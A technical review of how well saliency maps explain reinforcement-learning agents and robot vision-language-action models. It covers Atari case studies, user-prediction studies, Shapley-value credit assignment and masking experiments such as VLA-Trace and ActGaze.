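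"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tests claims that a salient object is the reason for an agent's behaviour. It uses Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which a researcher can set the state directly. The agents were trained with A2C, which learns a policy and a state value together, and gradient, blur and object saliency maps were drawn for the same states. An object's saliency was the average saliency in a box around it. The central assumption is that if an agent has learned a concept, the saliency of that concept should stay about the same when a change to the game preserves it.

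### Moving the tunnel

In a Breakout frame with a highly salient tunnel, Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not reappear. When they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together, the pattern did not reappear in mirror image either. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

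This is plausible because the convolutional layers in such networks apply the same filters everywhere on the screen, but the fully connected layer after them has separate weights for each position. An agent that always digs on the same side gets little practice with tunnels elsewhere. The test does not rule out that the agent still aims at tunnels on its usual side.

The assumption of constant saliency is also too strong. Suppose an agent perfectly understands tunnels and chooses between "left" and "right". Its logit for "right" is the signed distance $t$ from the paddle to the tunnel, positive when the tunnel is to the right, and its logit for "left" is always 0. If a blur hides the tunnel, the agent acts as if $t$ were 0.

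| Distance to tunnel | P(right), tunnel visible | P(right), tunnel hidden | Drop | Half the squared logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 8 |

The agent follows the same rule in both rows, but the tunnel's saliency doubles by one measure and grows sixteenfold by the score Greydanus and colleagues use. Anyone applying the constant-saliency test would wrongly conclude that this agent had not learned the concept. Atrey and colleagues measured only the saliency, but a more direct test would be to count how often the agent sends the ball towards the tunnel before and after the move.

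### A misleading score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player must travel along every passage on the board while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues found that the score display was often as salient in their maps as the figure the agent controlled. Because Amidar is deterministic, an agent could in principle memorise which action goes with which score. They therefore tested whether the agent used the score as a guide around the board.

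They altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it at one value for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged the results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 time steps.

Every alteration changed the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For each time step, Atrey and colleagues then compared how far the reward and the saliency had moved from their values in the unaltered game. These are the correlations between the two:

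| Change to the score | Object maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 at intervals | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number at intervals | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

Even at the largest correlation, 0.274, saliency accounts for less than 8% of the variation in reward. Only one of the four object-map correlations is statistically significant according to the main text, but three are according to the appendix. Neither count deserves much weight, because the p-values appear to have been calculated as if the 1,000 time steps were independent, although neighbouring steps are closely related.

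Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. But the map was partly right in highlighting the score, since the agent played worse when the score was altered. The steady saliency is also compatible with the memorised-route idea, because an agent that looks up its next move by score would depend on the display just as much when the number was wrong, and so would play badly. The map could not show how the agent used the score or how much a wrong score would harm its play.

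### Enemies near and far

In Atrey and colleagues' last case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient in the saliency maps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. If nearby enemies are more salient, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative.

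| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298. Its reported p-value of 0.35 fits the smaller number.)

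The main text of Atrey and colleagues' paper reports no correlation for any kind of map, but in the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer. Distance explained at most about 10% of the variation in salience. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation nearly vanished for all but enemy 1, where a weak one remained. This result supports their point better than the object maps they emphasise, because an attentive viewer could have noticed a real pattern in the blur maps and still been wrong about its cause. Perhaps enemies tended to be close in parts of the board where the agent was sensitive to everything.

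Distance is only a rough measure of danger, though. They added the horizontal and vertical distances, but the player and enemies have to follow passages, so an enemy a few pixels away may need a long detour to reach the player. An agent that responded only to real threats could produce the same weak correlations. They also didn't test whether the agent avoided the enemies it had supposedly identified.

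All three cases come from two deterministic games and one network design. Determinism probably favours the critique, because memorised routes and fixed locations work better when the game doesn't vary. The agents also had no memory, unlike the tunnelling agent of Greydanus and colleagues, so the Breakout result doesn't directly refute what they reported about that agent. The case studies show that a reasonable interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

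### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps for exploration, which is largely how Greydanus and colleagues used them. When Greydanus and colleagues watched their Pong agent, they first thought it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. They suspected a fixed routine only after seeing the saliency map. But they went too far when they treated the map as evidence that the agent had overfitted to its opponent. They could have tested this by changing how the opponent moves. They did confirm one kind of interpretation by planting hint pixels and checking that the maps highlighted them. They conclude that researchers will need many techniques to explain agents.

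A later study, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, responds to Atrey and colleagues' criticism by connecting maps to behaviour more systematically. It adds up the saliency on each type of object over 50 frames, then tests how the agents play when the objects change. Its main maps use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The main Breakout findings on saliency also held for gradient and perturbation maps.

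The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

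This is good evidence that saliency can help predict which change will break an agent. It also shows why depending on an object's pixels is different from having a concept of the object. The recoloured bricks kept their places and function, so an agent with a general concept of bricks should have coped. However, the comparison is between two families of algorithm, which differ in more than how much they depend on bricks.

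The same study tested choices in a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned nothing for the second ball, while others earned a reward each time they hit it. Each agent played 100 trials in which it could reach only one ball, and agents usually went for the ball that had been more salient. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference. This test comes closer to explaining behaviour because it measures what the agent does rather than producing another map. The method still needs someone to list the objects in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are hard to label.

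### Predicting an agent from its maps

If saliency maps explain behaviour, people who see them should be better at predicting what an agent will do. Many studies evaluate the maps with an easier question. Zuo and colleagues, for example, measured plausibility by asking participants whether a map matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable.

People find it difficult to predict even an image classifier's output from a saliency map. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps helped people notice some of the features a classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new images.

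The object maps of Iyer and colleagues did not significantly improve participants' predictions of Pac-Man's next move. In an easier task, the same participants saw a short clip followed by three maps and judged whether the maps came from that clip. The maps did come from the clip half the time, so guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 61% of the time, so many of them had trouble even connecting the maps to the game.

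Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, avoided the problem of distorted pixels by changing meaningful properties of objects in a simple strategy game, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%. They divided 124 people without AI training into four groups, who saw saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each action, both, or neither. At 14 points in the game, participants predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw its choice and their group's explanation, if any.

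At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both maps and bars did significantly better than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Seeing maps, with or without bars, had a smaller effect that was not significant (p = 0.086). The maps did seem to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 participants who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps.

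Predictions depended much more on the situation than on the explanation, and no group improved with practice. At three of the decision points, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best, apparently because the extra information was overwhelming. The instructions may also have encouraged people to read too much into the maps by describing them as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

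Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, asked whether it matters which moments of an agent's play people see. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people short videos of them, with or without LRP maps. Some videos showed randomly chosen moments, and others showed varied moments at which the agent's choice of action made a large difference to its expected return. The second kind of video significantly improved people's judgements of the agents, but adding maps did not. With the second kind, maps may have slightly improved people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies, but this difference was not significant either.

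Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant did not know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. Huber and colleagues suggest that maps are harder to interpret for agents than for classifiers. With a classifier, the viewer only has to identify the objects behind a label, whereas with an agent, the viewer must also work out how a highlighted region affects the agent's long-term policy.

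The worst result for saliency maps comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify the agents' goals from four kinds of explanation, answering four questions for each kind.

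| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With saliency maps, people's most common answer about the agent's goal was wrong for all four goals. For the agent that was trying to die, they most often said it wanted to eat dots. People were also generally overconfident across the four kinds of explanation.

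The comparison is somewhat unfair to SARFA, which aims to explain a single action rather than a goal. The moves of an agent that flees ghosts and of an agent whose goal is to be caught both depend on where the ghosts are, so a perfectly faithful map could highlight the same ghost for both. A viewer who assumes that Pac-Man avoids ghosts would then misread the second agent. Seeing which way each agent moves would let the viewer tell them apart, which probably explains much of the video's advantage.

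## From a single decision to a whole episode

A saliency map for one frame concerns one decision, but an agent's success depends on all of its decisions. Suppose the Breakout ball has just bounced off the paddle and is rising. Hiding it may change the action from "right" to "left", so the map marks the ball, but the change is harmless because the paddle has plenty of time to return. Hiding the ball just before it lands can change the action in the same way and lose the agent a life, yet the map may look similar.

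Small effects can mislead in the other direction. If hiding a region changes the action with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one changed action in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

At $p$ = 1%, this chance reaches 50% after 69 steps and 99.996% after 1,000. From the first changed action onwards, the episode differs slightly from the original.

Whether the difference matters depends on how many of the changed actions are harmful. If the action changes with probability $p$ at each step, and a share $q$ of the changed actions lose a life, the chance of losing at least one life in $T$ steps is $1 - (1-pq)^T$. Over 1,000 steps at $p$ = 1%, that is about 10% if one changed action in a hundred loses a life, and more than 99% if half of them do. A map of a single frame can help estimate $p$ but not $q$.

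### Behaviour, prediction and outcome

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three questions that are easy to confuse. For the Breakout ball, they are:

- Behaviour: how much does the ball's position influence this action?
- Prediction: how much does it influence the estimate of the return?
- Outcome: how much would the return itself change if the agent had to act without knowing where the ball is?

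Greydanus and colleagues' actor maps show how blurring part of a frame changes the agent's policy, and their critic maps show how it changes the agent's value estimate. Neither map measures the effect on the outcome of the episode, because the agent never acts on the blurred frame.

In noughts and crosses, hiding a square can change the outcome of a game without changing the agent's predicted return. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent that always draws against a perfect opponent, so its predicted return is zero in every position. Hiding a square can't change that prediction, so every square gets a score of zero. But in one position the opponent has two marks in a row, and an agent that can't see them may fail to block the row and then lose.

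To divide the credit among pieces of information, Beechey and colleagues use the Shapley value, with features in place of image patches. For a set $F$ of $n$ features, such as the coordinates of the ball and paddle, the credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \right]$$

Here $v(C)$ is the result when the agent observes only the features in $C$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. With two features, both fractions are ½.

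The three questions use the same formula with a different $v$. All three depend on the states $s'$ that the agent could be in, given the features it knows, $s_C$. The probabilities $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ reflect how often the agent visits each state when it follows its policy $\pi$. For behaviour, $v$ is the average probability of the action $a$ over those states:

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s')$$

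For prediction, $v$ is the average of the estimated state values $\hat V(s')$, with the same weights. For the outcome, the agent has to act:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

In the local version, the agent follows $\pi_C$ whenever it is in state $s$ and its normal policy in every other state. This measures what the information is worth in one state. In the global version, the agent follows $\pi_C$ in every state, so the information stays hidden for the whole episode.

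*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes each explanation as dividing up the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none. This difference is in probability for explanations of behaviour, and in return for explanations of prediction and outcome.

### A car at two junctions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second junction, where a sign points left and gives the distance as 2 miles. The car turns left and arrives. It loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the 10-mile junction and 9 from the 2-mile junction.

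Turning left at the 10-mile junction would lead to the destination by an equally long route. Turning right at the 2-mile junction would take the car off the map, for a return of −1.

The car visits both junctions equally often. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction. With neither, the car turns each way half the time.

| Junction | Quantity | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Credit for each feature |
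|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-mile | P(right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10-mile | predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| 10-mile | obtained return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2-mile | P(left) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2-mile | predicted return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| 2-mile | obtained return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |

For the obtained return at the 2-mile junction, the direction adds 5 if it comes first and nothing if the distance is already known, so its credit is 2.5. (The rows for behaviour and outcome match the results of Beechey and colleagues. The rows for prediction apply their 2023 formula to the same example.)

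The sign influences behaviour equally at both junctions, but it affects the outcome only at the 2-mile junction. At the 10-mile junction, its credit for the prediction is negative because the sign shows that the car is at the junction with the lower return. The negative credit does not mean that reading the sign harms the car.

The table also gives the distance half of the credit even if the car's network uses only the direction, which is questionable. The distance gets this credit because an observer who knew it could work out what the car would do. If the car really turned at random whenever it couldn't see the direction, the direction would get the full credit of 5 for the outcome at the 2-mile junction, and the distance would get 0.

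Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that draws the hidden features independently of the visible ones. It always assigns zero credit to a feature that the policy ignores, but it can create impossible signs, such as one that points left and gives 10 miles. In-painting images involves the same choice.

### When knowing more makes things worse

A feature's credit for the outcome can also be negative for a good reason. In a simulated taxi game where the taxi has to collect a passenger before driving to the destination, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the destination before the pick-up lowered the agent's return. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to drive to the destination too early.

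They found something similar in a small version of Minesweeper, where the agent loses 20 points for opening a mine. In one position, seeing that two mined squares were still unopened had negative credit for the outcome, meaning that the information was harmful. To help explain this, they calculated the credits for behaviour, which confirmed their suspicion that seeing an unopened square made the agent more likely to open it.

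The global version averages over a whole environment, so its ranking can be correct and still be a poor guide to a single decision. In a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal, the horizontal coordinate contributed 1.43 to the return and the vertical coordinate 0.64. In one square, however, the vertical coordinate was harmful, because on its own it made a wrong turn more likely.

### What has to be known about the environment

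Calculating credit for the outcome requires much more than access to the network's inputs and outputs. Someone has to list the features, estimate how often the agent visits each state, and restart the environment from the state in question. The environment must also supply the rewards. Beechey and colleagues used games small enough for them to do all this exactly. The largest, Minesweeper, had about 175,000 states and 16 features.

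Explaining even one frame of Breakout would be difficult. Playing 100 games of 1,000 steps for each of the 32 combinations of five objects would take 3.2 million steps. The agent also needs a policy for each combination. When the ball is hidden, this means estimating where it could be, given the paddle and the bricks, and few recorded frames will match both exactly. Beechey and colleagues suggest sampling the combinations and grouping features, but the method would still need a simulator or a good model of the missing contents.

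The global version has a further gap. If the car can't see the sign at the 10-mile junction, it may turn left and reach a junction that it never visits under its normal policy. The visit frequencies can't determine what it would do with partial information there, because it has no visits to count. The local version avoids this problem because the car can see everything at other junctions. (Both versions also leave out memory. $\pi_C$ depends only on what the agent can see now, although an agent with a recurrent memory could fill in some hidden features from earlier frames.)

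### Ranking moments instead of pixels

It may be better to ask which frames matter to the return before asking which pixels matter in a frame. The local credits give one way to rank frames, because their sum is always the full difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. That sum is 0 at the 10-mile junction and 5 at the 2-mile junction, so only the second decision is worth explaining to someone who wants to know why the car arrived.

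A method that needs far less computation ranks moments by the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values. With accurate Q-values, the gap would be 0 at the 10-mile junction and 10 at the 2-mile junction. Huber, Weitz and colleagues chose some of their Pac-Man clips in a similar way. However, the ranking can mislead when the Q-values are inaccurate. If an agent doesn't recognise a danger, it will assign similar values to all of its actions, and the moment will look unimportant even if it ended the game.

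Hiding information at one time step and measuring the final return doesn't rely on the agent's own estimates, but it runs into the problem of the "either" agent again. Suppose the ball takes 40 steps to fall and the paddle needs 15 to reach it. Hiding the ball for any one step delays the paddle by at most a step or two, so every step gets a score near zero, even though hiding the ball for all 40 steps makes the agent lose the life.

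Hiding the ball for blocks of steps is more informative than hiding it for one step at a time, and it takes fewer runs. For an episode of 1,000 steps, testing ten blocks with 100 replays each takes 1,000 replays, compared with 100,000 for testing every step. A researcher could then draw detailed maps only for the blocks that matter. The blocks should overlap, since a fixed boundary could split one fall of the ball between two blocks and leave the paddle enough time to reach the ball in both tests.

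### Masking while a robot acts

Robot researchers have tested the outcome more directly by repeatedly hiding part of the camera image while the robot carries out the task. Zhang and colleagues' Interventional Significance Score instead compares single actions along a fixed trajectory, so that errors can't accumulate. Agrawal and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same robot model, Evo-1, allowing a rare comparison of the two.

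In the one-step test, the robot always acted on the full image. Each time it received a new image, the researchers also ran the model on a masked copy and measured how much the planned movements changed. In the closed-loop test, the robot carried out the movements planned from the masked image. On the Meta-World tasks, it made 15 movements before receiving a new image, in which the patches ranked highest at that point were masked.

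The rankings came from the gradient-based method GRAF-VLA or from attention weights averaged over either the early layers or all layers. A control masked random patches. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, so a lower figure means the ranking was better at identifying important patches. Each Meta-World figure covers 500 episodes.

| Tasks | Patches masked | Random | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
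|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World | 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World | 50% | 33.2 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| LIBERO | 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO | 30% | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO | 50% | 52.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

All the rankings beat random masking by a wide margin. On LIBERO, the robot still completed 80.5% of tasks when a random 30% of the image was masked, but hardly any when the highest-ranked 30% was masked.

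Whether the one-step and closed-loop tests agree depends on the benchmark. On Meta-World, masking by attention changes the planned movements more, but masking by GRAF-VLA reduces the robot's success more. The tests agree better on LIBERO, where attention is slightly ahead in most one-step comparisons and masking by early-layer attention also reduces closed-loop success more at 10% and 30%.

Agrawal and colleagues also did the reverse, hiding all but the highest-ranked patches. With 30% of patches visible, the Meta-World robot completed 47.8% of tasks using GRAF-VLA's ranking and 22.8% using early-layer attention. On LIBERO, attention did better, with 56.0% to GRAF-VLA's 37.0%. With 70% visible, GRAF-VLA also led on LIBERO, 86.0% to 80.8%, although attention had done better at every level in the one-step test.

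Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues chose GRAF-VLA's settings by how well they worked in closed-loop tests, but left the attention method at its published settings. They write that the tuning tasks differed from the final test tasks, but they tuned on 50 Meta-World tasks and the benchmark has only 50. The random seeds did differ. A method tuned for success rates should do better on them than on changes in movement, so the comparison doesn't establish that gradients are generally better at finding what matters to an episode. The one-step results also list only one attention ranking, without specifying the layers, and include no random control.

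The LIBERO maps also often highlight corners of the image that have nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues think this happens because vision transformers tend to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If so, the corner matters because of its internal representation rather than its pixels, and masking it should hardly affect the robot. They didn't test this directly, although it would take only one extra set of episodes.

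### Hiding the target or the gripper

*VLA-Trace* hides whole objects or parts of the robot throughout the task, rather than ranking patches. It fills the hidden area with the background colour, black, or a coarse mosaic. The table shows how far each model's success rate fell, in percentage points, averaged over the four LIBERO task sets. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements.

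| Hidden | Fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Target object | black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Target object | mosaic | 29.2 | 13.9 | 18.5 |
| Gripper | background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper | black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Gripper | mosaic | 12.5 | 34.5 | −0.4 |
| Whole robot | background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
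| Whole robot | black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
| Background | black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Background | mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

The result depends heavily on the fill colour. For π0.5, hiding the gripper causes a drop of 52.9 points with the background colour but only 6.7 with black. A black gripper still has an outline, which shows where it is and roughly how it is turned. The model seems to depend much more on the gripper's position than on its appearance. For OpenVLA, the gripper matters more than the target when the fill is the background colour, but less when it is black.

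OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the gripper to be visible. It may rely on other information about the arm's position, but the masking test alone can't identify it.

Hiding the target doesn't always stop the robot. With the target painted over in the background colour, OpenVLA-OFT completed one of the ten long LIBERO tasks in every trial and nearly always failed the other nine. A fourth model, X-VLA, completed 94.2% of the tasks in the LIBERO-Object set with the target hidden, compared with 98.6% normally. It may have learned where the objects usually are, or the fill may have left traces of them. Moving the hidden object would help to distinguish these explanations, because a robot relying on learned locations would reach for the old place.

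The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. Without masking, π0.5 completed 75.0% of the long tasks in this experiment but 93.5% in another experiment in the same paper, a gap larger than several of the masking effects. *VLA-Trace* also scores these masks only by task success, not by the change in a single action, so it can't show whether one-step and episode rankings agree. Hiding the target would probably have a large one-step effect, but it would be interesting to know whether black and background-coloured grippers differ as much in their effect on a single action as they do in their effect on success.

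### Training a robot on relevance maps

If one-step maps contain information that matters over a whole episode, a robot should be able to learn from them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, tested this on a real two-armed robot with four precise tasks: putting a straw into a cup, pushing a soft hose into an opening, joining LEGO bricks and plugging in a 24-pin connector. The method has three stages:

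1. Train π0.5 on 200 demonstrations of a task in the usual way.
2. Freeze the model. Blur small regions of the camera images, or mask a whole camera, and measure how much worse the model predicts the demonstrated movement. Train a small "gaze" network to predict from the unaltered images which regions matter.
3. Continue training the robot model on the demonstrations, with an added penalty if its attention differs from the gaze network's map.

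The method tests only two regions per camera at each step of stage 2. A usable map of a single frame would need many more runs, but the gaze network can combine results from many frames, as the mask networks for Atari agents did.

The relevance score for a region $S$ is the rise in the prediction loss:

$$r(S) = \mathcal{L}(\text{image with } S \text{ blurred}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{image})$$

The change in error, $r(S)$, differs from the change in the robot's own action. Suppose the demonstrated movement is 1.0 and the model outputs 0.6 because of a reflection in the image. With the reflection blurred, it outputs 0.9. The squared change in the action is 0.09, so a map of action changes marks the reflection as important. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.01, so $r(S)$ is −0.15 and the reflection counts as harmful. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two measures agree on average for an ideal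 model with squared error, because its remaining errors are unrelated to anything in the image, but this agreement isn't guaranteed for real models.

The extra training raised success from 154 of 200 trials (77.0%) to 183 (91.5%). The gain was largest for the hose, where a shiny metal plate surrounds the opening, and success rose from 34 to 46 of 50 trials. People had marked the relevant regions in a sample of frames, which the method never used for training. The share of the model's attention inside those regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%.

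A gain of 14.5 points over 200 trials is unlikely to be chance, and the original model had a comparable number of training steps, so one-step relevance seems to carry information that helps a robot finish a task. But the gain doesn't show that the maps were faithful to the original model, because a map that only marked the hose and the opening could have helped just as much, whatever the model had been using.

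Zhu and colleagues compare ActGaze with two methods that learn from boxes an object detector draws around the relevant objects. On the hose and connector tasks, those methods succeeded in 55.0% and 62.5% of trials, against 87.5% for ActGaze. But one method predicts the boxes' coordinates and the other reconstructs the image inside them, while ActGaze aligns the model's attention with a gaze map. A closer test would align attention with the boxes in the same way.

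The ablation probably also overstates how much the blurring test helps. Success on the straw and LEGO tasks was 92.5% with the full method and 37.5% without the test. But without the test, the gaze map became almost uniform, and training then pushed the model to spread its attention over the whole image, which could easily damage a good model.

Other results were modest. With extra LEGO bricks scattered around the target, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with ActGaze and 13 without it. Under a strong lamp, both versions succeeded in 11. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the blurring and retraining on the LEGO task to see whether a better robot would produce better maps. Success rose from 78% to 90% after the first round, but only to 92% after the fourth. They suggest that the original model's biases may carry over between rounds, since each new map depends on what the model has already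 learned to use.
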